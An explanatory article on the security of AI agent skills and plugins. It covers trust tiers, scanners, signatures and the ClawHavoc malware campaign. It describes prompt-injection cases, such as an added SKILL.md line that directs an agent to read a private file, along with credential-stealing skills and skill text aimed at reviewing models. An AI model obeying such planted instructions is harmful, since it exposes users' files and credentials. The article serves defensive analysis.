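# Running agent skills and plugins from trusted sources: scanning, permissions and blocking

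## What agent skills and plugins are, and when their code runs

Agent skills and plugins are packages that give an AI agent new abilities. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools to read and edit files, run terminal commands and call online services. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with a few scripts, that the agent loads for relevant tasks. A plugin is a larger package that may hold several skills, together with code that runs inside the agent program or beside it. People can install both from registries, which are public catalogues that some products call marketplaces or hubs. Installed skills and plugins usually run with much of the user's own access to the computer.

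Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) uses a skill for PDF files as its worked example. Claude could already understand PDFs but had trouble filling in forms, so the skill supplied instructions for doing that, along with a Python script. On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard, also called Agent Skills, so that a skill written for one agent would work in others. Agent Skills now lists JetBrains' Junie and Google's Gemini CLI among the agents that support it, and the same skill folder works in OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

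Registries then grew very fast. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found that the number of new skills per day stayed flat until mid-January 2026 and reached several hundred by early February. They put one registry, skills.sh, at more than a million skills, which is too many to read by hand.

### What a skill and a plugin contain

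A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* divides it into a short header and a body of instructions, which can take any format. The header must include a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The author can also include scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files. An optional header field, allowed-tools, lists pre-approved tools that the skill may use. The standard marks this field as experimental, and support for it varies between agents.

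The header has no field for a signature or a fingerprint of the contents. An author can include their name, but only as free text, which anyone could copy. So the format provides no evidence of who published a package or whether anyone has altered it since (its provenance). That evidence has to come from wherever the user got the folder.

Plugins vary more from product to product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can bundle several kinds of component, which Anthropic's *Plugins overview* describes:

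- skills, in the format above
- subagents, which are secondary agents that the main one can hand work to
- hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at set points, such as after every edit
- MCP servers, which are programs that offer the model extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol

Hooks differ from the rest because the agent program itself runs them at the set point, whether or not the model would have chosen to.

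### One skill from installation to use

Agent Skills' *Quickstart* teaches the format with a skill that rolls dice. Its author put the command directly into the instructions. With the command moved to a script of its own, the folder would hold two files, SKILL.md and scripts/roll.sh, and SKILL.md might read:

```
---
name: roll-dice
description: Rolls a die with any number of sides. Use for dice rolls.
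---
Run scripts/roll.sh with the number of sides.
Tell the user the number it prints.
```

To install the skill, the user copies its folder into a directory where the agent looks for skills. Copying the folder doesn't run anything in it. At the start of the next session, the agent searches that directory and reads only the skill's name and description, which take up 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

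The user then asks the agent to roll a twenty-sided die. The model matches the request to the description, loads the two lines of instructions and runs the script with the number 20. Many agents ask for permission at this point, and the tutorial prepares readers for the prompt. The script prints a number, and the model gives it to the user.

The model didn't need to read roll.sh to run it. Anthropic presents this as an advantage of the PDF skill, because Claude can run the form-reading script without loading either the script or the PDF, which saves tokens and gives the same result every time. But the only information the model has about a script may be the sentence in SKILL.md that describes it, so a script can run when neither the model nor the user has read its code.

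### The moments at which a package can act

Copying the dice folder is harmless, but installation can involve more than copying. Some Claude Code plugins install by running a command that their marketplace specifies. Claude Code shows the command and waits for the user to accept it, though an automated setup script can accept it in advance. Installing a plugin also installs and enables any plugins it depends on. An update is also a kind of installation, since it replaces the old files with new ones.

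When the agent starts, it adds the description of each skill the model may call on to the model's context, the text from which the model works. A skill that someone installed months ago and forgot therefore still adds a few lines of its author's wording to every session. Plugins also start their MCP servers at this stage, and their hooks become active. The software company Red Hat, in guidance for plugin developers from August 2026, points out that a hook tied to the start of a session runs before the user has typed anything. Users often want plugins to run automatically. For example, Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes an official plugin that, once installed, automatically makes Claude review its own code changes for vulnerabilities.

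The agent then loads a skill's full instructions. Under the open standard, this means reading a file. Claude Code can also run commands at this point. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that a line of SKILL.md can contain a shell command, which Claude Code runs and replaces with its output before the model sees the text. A skill for summarising code changes can use this to include the latest changes. These commands never trigger a permission prompt. Claude Code checks them against the user's permission rules and, outside its automatic mode, abandons the skill if the rules don't allow them. A skill can also register hooks when it loads, and those keep running for the rest of the session.

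A skill's instructions also remain in the conversation on later turns. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to free up space, it reattaches up to 5,000 tokens from each of the most recently used skills, whether their instructions are good or bad. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for agent developers, recommends this kind of protection because an agent that lost its instructions halfway through a task would get worse without any visible error.

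Last, the agent runs the bundled scripts when the instructions call for them. Products differ in how readily they allow this. In Microsoft's agent framework, for example, scripts in a skill folder run only if the developer has supplied a component to run them. In Claude Code, anything a plugin runs has the user's privileges.

### Why the instructions matter as much as the code

Suppose someone leaves roll.sh unchanged but adds a sentence to SKILL.md that tells the agent to read a private file and include the contents in its answer. The agent already has a tool for reading files, and the new sentence reaches the model the same way as the two original ones. A reviewer who checked only the script would find nothing wrong.

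For this reason Red Hat tells reviewers to read a skill file as they would read code with full permissions. Conventional code analysis cannot analyse English prose, but some scanners use language models to examine it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Snyk, describe such scanners, as does *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Red Hat's statement that skill files have no automated defence is therefore too strong. Attackers often use both code and prose. All 76 malicious skills that Snyk's researchers confirmed contained harmful code, and 91% also contained deceptive instructions.

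A supply-chain compromise reaches people through software or a publisher they already rely on. The attacker takes over the publisher's account, or a component the publisher builds on, and distributes the harmful version under the usual name through the usual channel. For many plugins that channel is a code repository, where, as Red Hat notes, one malicious change on the branch that users install from reaches everyone who installs afterwards. A plugin may also connect to an MCP server on somebody else's machine, and whoever controls that server can change what it returns without touching the plugin. The user approved the installation but did not separately approve the components and servers the plugin depends on.

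Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a web page or an email can end up directing the agent. Yang and colleagues describe the same weakness in tools, where the model treats a tool's description as trusted context and a malicious description can steer it. Skills fit the definition awkwardly, because a skill's text is supposed to instruct the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore count a skill's instructions as prompt injection when they are hidden or deceptive and fall outside the skill's stated purpose. That seems reasonable, although somebody has to judge what the purpose covers. A skill written in good faith can also expose the agent to injection by bringing in outside content. The same team's scanner found that 17.7% of the skills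 on ClawHub, a large open registry, bring in third-party content, and whoever controls that content could use it to give the agent instructions.

### Three meanings of "executed automatically"

Letting trusted skills "run automatically" might mean that packages install or update without asking the user, that the agent loads them without asking, or that they can run commands without asking. Products have separate settings for these.

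Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces by default, but users have to turn on automatic updates for the community marketplace and third-party ones. Most agents let the model choose which skill to load. The code editor Zed, however, asks the user before its agent invokes a skill that the user created or installed, though not before it invokes one that comes with the editor. In Claude Code, a skill can use the tools listed in its allowed-tools field without asking for permission until the user sends the next message. Anthropic warns that a skill can give itself broad access this way and advises people to review the field in any repository's skills before they run Claude Code there.

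A product can update skills automatically but block the most direct way for their code to run. Claude Code can copy skills from a user's online Claude account to their computer. In a terminal session, it checks for changes about every ten minutes during active work and applies them without a restart, and the model can load the updated skill on its own. But Claude Code doesn't run the shell commands embedded in such a skill on the user's machine.

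Automatic updating, automatic loading and permission to run commands carry different risks. After an automatic update, a user may no longer have the version they looked at, which is the main worry in a supply-chain compromise. Automatic loading exposes the model to whatever the text contains. Permission to run commands largely determines how much harm can follow before a person notices.

### When the source and the scanner disagree

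When Anthropic introduced skills, it advised users to install them only from trusted sources and to thoroughly audit any from less trusted ones. A trusted source is a publisher, repository or catalogue that the product or its user has marked as deserving lighter checks. Claude Code accepts the names of Anthropic's official and community marketplaces only when the catalogue is in Anthropic's own GitHub repositories. This check provides decent evidence of where a plugin was listed, but weaker evidence of what it contains today. Anthropic notes that a plugin from any marketplace, including official ones, can run code with the user's privileges.

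A scanner inspects the package and returns findings and a verdict, such as safe, caution or dangerous. But useful packages often do things that look dangerous. For example, skills that deploy websites and skills that steal credentials both have to read credentials and open network connections. Red Hat gives reviewers a list of warning signs but says a legitimate skill may show most of them, so the reviewer has to decide whether the skill's purpose justifies each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' detectors for critical problems flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but one of their lower-severity detectors flagged 9%.

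So the two signals will sometimes conflict. If the product goes by the scanner, it will block some harmless packages from reputable publishers, and users will be annoyed or learn to click past the warning. If it goes by the source, it will wave through the harmful update on the day an attacker takes over a publisher's account. When the source is trusted and the code looks dangerous, which signal should win? There are four main positions:

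- Trust the source: a good publisher's record says more about a package than a scanner's reading of its code, so official packages should run without further checks.
- Scan everything: each package should face the same inspection whoever wrote it, because a harmful release from a compromised publisher arrives under the same name as a sound one.
- Limit what any package can do: the agent should confine all packages to the files, network addresses and commands they need, so that a wrong judgement about one of them does less damage.
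- Let the user or organisation decide: the product should show where a package comes from and what the scanner found, and leave the choice to whoever answers for the machine.

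## The case for trusting the source

People who run an agent have already let its maker's code onto their computers. Installing a skill or plugin from the same maker adds more of that maker's code, with much the same access. It seems odd to scan the skill or plugin when nobody scans the agent that loads it.

This argument is strongest for Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research. The company's *Skills System* explains that the official optional skills are in the same code repository as Hermes. Anyone who could slip harmful code into one of those skills could probably change the agent too, and would reach far more people that way.

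The argument is weaker for packages that reach users by a separate route. If a vendor releases plugins through a separate registry account, an attacker who takes over that account can tamper with the plugins without compromising the agent. The argument doesn't apply to other companies' skills, because a Hermes user who installs a skill from OpenAI's repository may never have run any OpenAI code before.

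For other companies, the case rests on accountability and review. A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose. MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026) points out that an attacker with free, anonymous accounts can open another after each malicious release, whereas an identity that took money or effort to establish can be used for only one. When something goes wrong, a known identity also makes it possible to work out who shipped the package and warn the people who rely on it. All of this deters dishonest publishers, but it does much less against someone who has stolen an honest publisher's account.

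Publishers can also investigate a scanner's warnings once, so that each user doesn't have to. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes release steps that require the company's teams to fix each high-risk finding or record why they accepted it. A team that knows why its skill reads a credential can judge that finding better than a user looking at an installation prompt.

### False alarms on ordinary code

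If a scanner mostly flags harmless code, skipping it for reputable publishers sacrifices little security. Hermes's own scanner, Nous Research's *Skills Guard*, offers some support for this. Its July 2026 code compares each line of a skill with about 120 text patterns, each with a severity. A single critical match makes the verdict "dangerous". If there are none, a single high-severity match makes it "caution", and anything less is "safe".

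One of the critical patterns matches a line of Python that reads an API key (a password for an online service) from the computer's environment settings. This is a normal way for a script to use a paid service, and Hermes has a header field in which a skill can declare the keys it needs. A skill that reads its key this way can still get the worst verdict. Any mention of CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, files in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents, is also critical, so a skill that helps people write those files would count as dangerous.

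Nous Research has fixed some patterns of this kind. According to comments in the code, the scanner should no longer flag a setup guide as stealing secrets for telling users to save their own keys in a local file. The standard allowed-tools header field no longer affects the verdict either.

Other scanners make similar mistakes. The skill directory agentskill.sh reported "system command execution" in one of Hermes's own skills. The line it flagged was advice about software testing that mentioned `platform.system()`, a function that returns the name of the operating system.

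Gen Agent Trust Hub's scanner produced different results in two audits involving a common installation command, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. In April 2026, *hermes-agent* (2026) failed a skill that documented this way of installing Hermes, partly because of the real risk that someone could later change the remote script. In May, Gen Agent Trust Hub in effect trusted the source when it rated another skill with the same kind of command safe, noting that the script came from Nous Research's official repository and that this was the standard way to install the tool.

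These examples show how false alarms arise but not how common they are. The number of false alarms also varies between scanners. Snyk's detectors for critical problems, as mentioned earlier, raised none on the most popular skills. This argument is strongest against simple pattern matching, and a better scanner would weaken it.

### Source tiers in Hermes Agent

Hermes decides whether to install a skill by combining the scanner's verdict with a trust level based on the source. The policy table in its code has these results:

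| Trust level | Safe verdict | Caution verdict | Dangerous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Installed | Installed | Installed |
| Trusted | Installed | Installed | Refused |
| Community | Installed | Refused | Refused |
| Agent-created | Saved | Saved | "Ask" |

The built-in level covers skills that ship with Hermes and the official optional ones. The trusted level covers four GitHub repositories:

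- openai/skills
- anthropics/skills
- huggingface/skills
- NVIDIA/skills

Skills from anywhere else count as community skills, apart from those the agent writes for itself. The list seems stable. MolTrust found the same four repositories in June 2026, and Nous Research still named them in its documentation in late October. (A comment at the top of the July code mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the list that the program actually uses has all four.)

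The trusted and community rows differ only for a caution verdict, which blocks a community skill but not a trusted one. A user who has reviewed the community skill can override that block with the `--force` option, but the option can't override a dangerous verdict on either kind of skill. Being on the trusted list therefore only saves users of OpenAI's or Anthropic's skills from having to add `--force` after a caution verdict. Hermes extends full trust only to its own skills, which no verdict can block.

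The false alarms described in the previous section can also affect skills in Anthropic's repository. If one of these skills reads an API key in the ordinary way, Hermes can classify it as dangerous and refuse to install it, and the user cannot override the refusal.

The last row is more lenient than it looks. "Ask" gives the agent an error, and the agent can try again without the flagged content; the user isn't prompted. This check is also off by default, so Hermes normally saves the skills it writes for itself without scanning them.

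Hermes treats a skill found through skills.sh as trusted if it comes from one of the four repositories, because trust depends on the repository and not on the catalogue that lists it. It does not treat a repository as trusted just because its name is similar or its owner has chosen the account name "official".

Trusting a skill at installation also doesn't give it permission to run commands. Nous Research's *Security* describes how Hermes, on a user's own machine, checks terminal commands against a list of dangerous patterns. Its approval rules depend on the command, not on which skill led the agent to it. By default, a second language model approves low-risk matches, refuses clearly dangerous ones and passes uncertain ones to the user.

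Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* calls the scanner "a review aid" and tells users to read a third-party skill's code and scripts before installing it. That limited role partly supports trusting the source, because users lose little by skipping a weak check. But the policy makes no exception for the four trusted repositories, so a user who follows it would still read an OpenAI skill first.

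### Official packages in OpenClaw

*Install plugins* describes two exemptions that OpenClaw, another open-source agent, gives official plugins. The first concerns the trust record that OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, keeps for each release. Before downloading a community plugin from ClawHub, OpenClaw checks this record and refuses the release if ClawHub has blocked it. It skips this check for plugins bundled with OpenClaw and for official plugins that the user installs directly from ClawHub.

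Bundled plugins and verified first-party plugins are also exempt from capability consent, the step in which a user reviews and accepts what a plugin will be able to do. The exemption doesn't give a plugin access to online accounts, operating-system permissions or permission to use tools at run time. An official calendar plugin, for example, would still need the user to connect their calendar.

OpenClaw doesn't extend this trust to local copies, even if the package name exactly matches an official plugin's, and `--force` doesn't change that. If a messaging channel needs a trusted plugin and OpenClaw finds a local copy instead, it keeps the channel blocked until the user installs the official package and removes the copy. This is sensible because anyone who can write to the folder can edit a local copy and keep its name. OpenClaw fixed a flaw of this type in version 2026.4.10. Before then,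 according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43571*, channel setup could pick a plugin from the user's workspace over the bundled one.

A Claw is a package that can install plugins as its dependencies. When a Claw installs an official plugin, OpenClaw does not exempt the plugin from the release check. One plausible reason is that the user chose the Claw and may not know which plugins come with it.

An official plugin that skips the check at installation may still have been checked earlier. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub holds back new releases while it runs automated security checks on the exact files, and it doesn't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, keep failing or time out. Skipping the installation check therefore mainly removes a second check, which would matter if ClawHub learned of a problem with a release after publishing it.

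### How registries establish who a publisher is

Exemptions like these are only as reliable as the evidence that a package is official. ClawHub rejects a plugin named @openclaw/calendar, for example, unless the person publishing it has access to the "openclaw" owner account. Skill authors also can't use "official", "verified" or "trusted" as topic labels. If someone else already holds a name, its rightful owner can file a claim, and OpenClaw accepts evidence such as a project's GitHub history, proof of controlling a web domain, or control of the same name in another package registry.

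The registry for MCP servers takes a similar approach. According to Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher who logs in with GitHub must use a server name that contains their GitHub username. A publisher who proves control of a domain must use a name based on that domain.

All of this proves that whoever published the package controlled a particular account or domain at the time. That helps against impostors, but it doesn't show whether the account's owner was the one using it.

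ClawHub offers plugin publishers a way to reduce the risk of stolen publishing credentials. After a first ordinary release, a plugin's managers can allow one automated workflow in one GitHub repository to publish later versions. ClawHub then checks that a release came from that workflow, so the publisher doesn't have to keep a long-lived access token in the repository. Some kinds of release still need a token, and anyone who can change the repository may still be able to publish through it.

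Badges usually add a check on the organisation behind the account. According to GitHub's *About marketplace badges*, a badge on a GitHub Marketplace app means that the organisation has proved it owns its domain, confirmed an email address and required two-factor login. Docker reviews publishers by hand to confirm that they are who they claim to be, but its Verified Publisher badge, like GitHub's badge, is not a judgement on the code. Docker's badge now covers agents and MCP servers as well as software images.

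The labels aren't interchangeable either, because for now each product defines its own. In Hermes's plugin catalogue, "verified" means that Nous Research has confirmed that the plugin comes from the company whose product it connects to. NVIDIA uses the same word for skills that it has scanned, signed and documented. A common standard for plugin packages, Agent Plugins 1.0, came out in August 2026, but it deliberately leaves out installation and marketplaces, according to Apache Magpie, a project that distributes skills for many agents.

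### What a signature proves

A signature can show that files haven't changed since a particular publisher signed them. When NVIDIA announced its signed skills, it argued that many registries can identify who uploaded a package, but far fewer let users verify the downloaded files.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how NVIDIA signs the whole skill folder, including SKILL.md, the scripts and the reference files, and puts the signature in a separate file called `skill.oms.sig`. To check the signature, a user needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, which identifies the signer. Verification fails if anyone has altered a signed file. A strict check also fails if someone has added a file, although users can choose to ignore unsigned additions. NVIDIA recommends the strict check for production use, but the example commands in its announcement include the option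 that ignores additions.

If the publisher of the dice-rolling skill from the previous section signs it and someone else then adds a sentence to SKILL.md telling the agent to read a private file, verification fails. But verification succeeds if the publisher adds the sentence and signs the folder again, or if a thief who can sign as the publisher does the same. As NVIDIA writes, "signing does not prove a skill is safe."

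NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. For new users, the signature's protection therefore depends partly on that repository's security, unless they confirm the certificate some other way. The signature gives more independent protection to users who saved the certificate earlier.

A signature is most valuable when it follows a review. Before NVIDIA signs a skill's folder, it scans the skill, has agents try tasks with and without it to see whether it helps, and requires a skill card that describes its owner, purpose and known risks. Users can verify the signature to confirm that they have the files NVIDIA signed, but they still have to trust that NVIDIA reviewed them well.

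Hermes doesn't use all of this evidence. According to the comment beside NVIDIA's entry in its trusted list, skills without a signature don't get into the catalogue. But the code that assigns the trust level only compares the repository's name with the list and never verifies a signature.

### The trouble with a fixed list

MolTrust objects that community publishers can't earn a place on Hermes's list. Someone who has shipped good skills for a year has the same standing as someone who opened an account five minutes ago, and a repository moves up only if the maintainers accept a change to Hermes's code. MolTrust would let any publisher prove their identity through an open system and give verified publishers their own row in the policy table, while the scanner would still check everything. MolTrust has a commercial interest in this proposal because it sells identity services for agents, which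 it discloses.

A list of trusted repositories also depends on the security of the accounts that control them. Hermes trusts whatever is in anthropics/skills at the time of installation, so an attacker who gained write access to that repository would inherit its trust level. Attackers have compromised trusted publishers before. Verified identity wouldn't solve this either, as MolTrust acknowledges. It cites xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, to which a contributor added a backdoor after roughly three years of legitimate work.

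Nous Research has run into the same problem elsewhere in Hermes. Users can mark one of their own project folders as trusted so that Hermes loads the skills inside it. The company points out that those skills can change every time the user downloads new code, so even in a trusted project, Hermes scans each skill, scans it again when it changes, and refuses to load any it finds dangerous.

Defenders of a short list can reply that it was never meant to cover everyone. Being left off does a publisher little harm, since Hermes still installs community skills with a safe verdict and lets users override a caution verdict. But this reply doesn't address the risk of a stolen account.

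It is better to trust reviewed versions of individual packages than whole repositories. Hermes has started doing this for plugins. Each entry in its catalogue, described in Nous Research's *Plugin Catalog*, points to one exact version of a plugin's code that a maintainer has reviewed. Outside developers can submit their plugins, so the catalogue can grow beyond a few famous companies. If an attacker takes over a developer's account and uploads harmful code, people who install through the catalogue still get the reviewed version until a maintainer approves a new one. Nous Research can also remove a plugin after an incident, and Hermes will then refuse to install or load it unless the user has deliberately chosen to keep it.

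The catalogue also spares users some false alarms. Hermes scans a plugin when its developer submits it, and a reviewer looks at any caution findings, so a user who installs that exact version doesn't have to deal with them. A dangerous verdict still blocks the plugin at both submission and installation.

This approach takes a lot of work because a person has to review every plugin and every update. Nous Research still says that a catalogue entry is not a security audit, and it advises people to read the code of any plugin they give credentials to. The safety of plugins that extend the Hermes desktop app depends heavily on the reviewer, because their code runs inside the app without a sandbox and can do anything the app can. The catalogue also covers only plugins, some of which bundle skills. When a user installs a skill on its own, Hermes still relies on the list of four repositories.

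## The case for scanning every skill, whoever wrote it

An attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account can release harmful skills under the publisher's name, and perhaps with its signature, so no check on the source will catch them. A scanner that inspects the files might detect them, because the files have changed.

This is the main reason to scan official packages as well as community ones. It is also a reason to block the installation of any package with a serious scan verdict, whatever its source, which Hermes doesn't do for its built-in skills.

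*SkillAudit* (2026) describes a scanner whose developers deliberately tuned it to report too much, because missing a real vulnerability does more harm than a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose recovering from a credential theft takes as much work as reviewing 5,000 false alarms, and a scanner raises a false alarm on one package in ten. Scanning would then save as much work as it creates if it stopped one such theft per 50,000 packages. This calculation leaves out the loss from blocking useful packages, and official packages are presumably harmful less often than community ones. But one in 50,000 is low enough that scanning could be worthwhile even for publishers with very good records.

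### The malicious skills on ClawHub

Scanning spread after attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub in early 2026. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi (2026) used his OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube utilities, Google Workspace integrations and other popular tools. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program. The skills' professional-looking documentation told users to first install a "prerequisite" that was actually malware. On Macs this was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*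 (Underhill, 2026), the attackers focused on people who kept OpenClaw running all the time, often on a dedicated computer. By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

On 5 February Snyk (2026) published ToxicSkills, an audit of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Its scanners found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%) and an issue of some severity in 1,467. Snyk's staff confirmed 76 skills as malicious, and eight of those could still be downloaded when the audit came out. The headline, "1467 Malicious Payloads", is wrong because that figure includes every skill with any security flaw, such as careless handling of passwords. Snyk later corrected the share of ClawHub skills with hardcoded secrets from 10.9% in the original post to 0.7% in the write-up by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

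Both companies sell security products and used their reports to promote their own scanners. Other firms found malicious skills too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that Bitdefender found about 17% of the skills it analysed to be malicious and that Trend Micro confirmed the Atomic Stealer infections. These firms also have something to sell, but academic researchers have since examined the files. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 597 of the reported skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. The attack was real, but the headline counts partly reflect the same people uploading the same files repeatedly.

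As far as these reports show, the ClawHavoc skills came from ordinary accounts on an open registry, not from hijacked official accounts. ClawHavoc is therefore strong evidence for scanning community skills, but only indirect evidence for scanning Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

OpenClaw reacted quickly. On 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, it announced that VirusTotal, a service that collects information about malware, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. OpenClaw describes the steps:

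1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and calculates the archive's fingerprint.
2. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database.
3. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that archive, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model summarises what the skill does from a security point of view.
4. ClawHub approves a skill with a benign verdict, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
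5. It scans all active skills again every day.

ClawHub now holds skills back while the scan runs, but at first it didn't. OpenClaw expected some false alarms and told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

### What each method reads and what it can conclude

Pattern matching, which Hermes's scanner relies on, is the simplest method. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) use 41 rules in *Scan Before You Install*, including some they wrote specifically for skills. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) use 58,674 general-purpose rules in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. A match shows that the skill contains text of a certain form, but not that the code ever runs or that a sentence is an instruction rather than a warning. Gandhi and colleagues therefore discard some matches, such as those in sentences that tell the agent *not* to do something, in documented examples of attacks and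 in placeholder passwords.

Data-flow analysis follows a value from where the script obtains it to where it is used. Gandhi and colleagues give each value two labels, one for whether it should be allowed to control an operation and one for whether it is private. Text from a public web page isn't private, so a script may send it anywhere, but the text shouldn't determine which command the computer runs. If the scanner can't determine what a function does, it treats the function's output as dependent on the untrusted text.

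This method can show that a password may end up in an outgoing message. That is much more informative than finding separately that a script reads a password and that it uses the network. But a script that logs in to a service also sends a password. The code doesn't show whether the user wanted the recipient to have it, so the scanner marks such cases as unresolved.

A malware reputation service can show whether anyone has already identified a file as harmful. The scanner sends the file's fingerprint, and the service returns any existing record of that file. A match with known malware is strong evidence of harm, but the lack of a match means little for a new skill because a new file has no history. VirusTotal (2026) offers an OpenClaw plugin that checks files as they appear in the agent's folders and can quarantine known malware. For instruction files such as SKILL.md, the plugin sends only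 the fingerprint by default to keep prompts private, so the service has nothing to report unless someone has already submitted the same file.

A language model can compare what a skill claims to do with what it does by reading its instructions and code together. In the dice-rolling skill, for example, a model can flag an added request to read a private file as unrelated to dice, even if the request matches no known pattern. Yang and colleagues recommend using language models to find flaws that depend on meaning, and fixed rules to find software with known flaws.

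The skill's text may also contain instructions meant for the model that reviews it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat everything their auditor reads as untrusted. Gandhi and colleagues give their reviewing model no tools, and they accept a finding only if the model quotes the exact passage and explains which limit it crosses. The choice of model also affects the verdict. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a public leaderboard of risky skills, records which model judged each skill and compares scores only when the same model produced them. Its model reads the skills without running them, so the leaderboard's claims about run-time behavior are inferences.

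Reviews by language models can be slow. When Truong-Le and colleagues' system judged skills from their contents alone, it took a median of more than five minutes per skill on eight data-centre GPUs. That would annoy a user waiting for an installation, but a registry can review each release once for everybody.

Dependency checks cover the outside software that a skill installs. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, looks up that software in OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities. Gandhi and colleagues also check the addresses a skill installs software from and flag unencrypted connections. These checks can show that a skill relies on a version with a published flaw or downloads software unsafely, but not whether an attacker could exploit the flaw through that skill. They also miss flaws that nobody has published.

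None of these methods runs the skill. To see what it does, Truong-Le and colleagues run each skill in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and network addresses that code can reach and the commands it can run. An agent reads SKILL.md, creates dummy input files and tries the parts that seem safe, such as help commands and tests. It skips any step that could steal real credentials, send data out or install something permanent, and records what it skipped and why. Monitoring tools record the programs that start, the network traffic and any changes to files. Each attempt lasts at most five minutes.

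Running a skill in a sandbox gives direct evidence of its behaviour, and it improved the system's results more than the pattern matches did. But a harmful step might depend on a condition that never arises in the sandbox, and the agent might try different steps on another run. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore don't treat an uneventful run as proof that a skill is harmless. If the agent reports that it refused to send credentials, they count this against the skill only if they can trace the request to the skill's own files.

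### From findings to a verdict

A scanner may return several findings for one skill, which it must combine into a single rating. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* guide describes a points system for doing this. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. Executable scripts multiply the score by 1.3. SkillSpector rates a skill as safe if the total is 20 or less, recommends caution from 21 to 50, and returns "do not install" for anything higher.

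SkillSpector scans a skill without running it. It first uses pattern matching, code analysis and dependency checks. An optional second stage uses a language model to examine the context and remove false alarms.

The formula is easy to follow, though the guide doesn't seem to apply it consistently. Its sample report gives 78 points to a skill with two high findings in a script, but the formula gives 65. Because the formula adds points, eleven low findings make 55, enough for "do not install" even if none of them matters much.

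Truong-Le and colleagues limit this effect when they score the evidence from their sandbox. A suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity. It keeps the full score if the sandbox recorded the behaviour, and usually gets a lower one if the skill only contains an instruction to do it. The highest-scoring pattern then counts in full, and each of the others adds a tenth of its score. A medium pattern and a low one that both ran would total 74 points rather than 110, before any bonus for independent evidence. The researchers haven't tested how much these weights matter. A language model makes the final decision using this score and the other evidence.

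MalSkills, the system built by Wang and colleagues, looks for connections between findings. It works in three stages:

1. It lists the operations in the skill that could affect security, such as reading a credential or contacting a server. A conventional code parser finds most of them. A language model looks for less obvious ones, including those that appear only in the written instructions, and its prompt tells it to extract evidence and not to give a verdict.
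2. It builds a graph that links each operation to the file it came from and the data it uses, and shows where data passes from one operation to another.
3. It searches the graph for chains of operations that match known kinds of attack. A language model then judges the evidence in context, and can also pick out suspicious chains that match no known attack.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill presented as a troubleshooting aid. Its SKILL.md file has instructions for the agent to collect diagnostic information. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the collection and gives an upload address, and a script uploads everything. Sending diagnostic files to a support team is normal, so a reviewer who read only the script might see nothing wrong. The graph shows that the script also uploads the credentials.

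Without the language model's judgement in the third stage, MalSkills flagged about half of the harmless skills in its test set, compared with 5% for the full system.

### Why harmless code sets off alarms

A plugin that only opens the user's notes in a text editor might contain a skill with a short Python script that starts the editor. SkillSpector has a high-severity rule against scripts that start other programs, so the script gets 25 points. The multiplier for executable scripts raises this to 32.5, and the recommendation is "caution". If the script can start either of two editors, and the scanner counts the line that starts each one separately, the score reaches 65 and the recommendation becomes "do not install", even though the plugin is no more dangerous than before.

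The author can't fix this finding, because the plugin would be useless if it didn't start another program. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lets a team either fix a critical or high finding or formally accept it, as do the release steps for NVIDIA's own skills. Here a reviewer could accept the finding and record that the plugin's purpose is to start the editor.

Other methods could help the reviewer decide by adding context that the original match lacked. Data-flow analysis could show that the editor's name is fixed in the script and doesn't come from a web page. Running the script in a sandbox could show that the editor opens and no network traffic follows. A language model could confirm that the description mentions the editor.

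The scanner needs this context because the same line of code could start a program that steals passwords. Whether the line is harmful depends on which program it starts, who chose that program and whether the user wanted it to run. Much of that information is outside the line, and some is outside the package.

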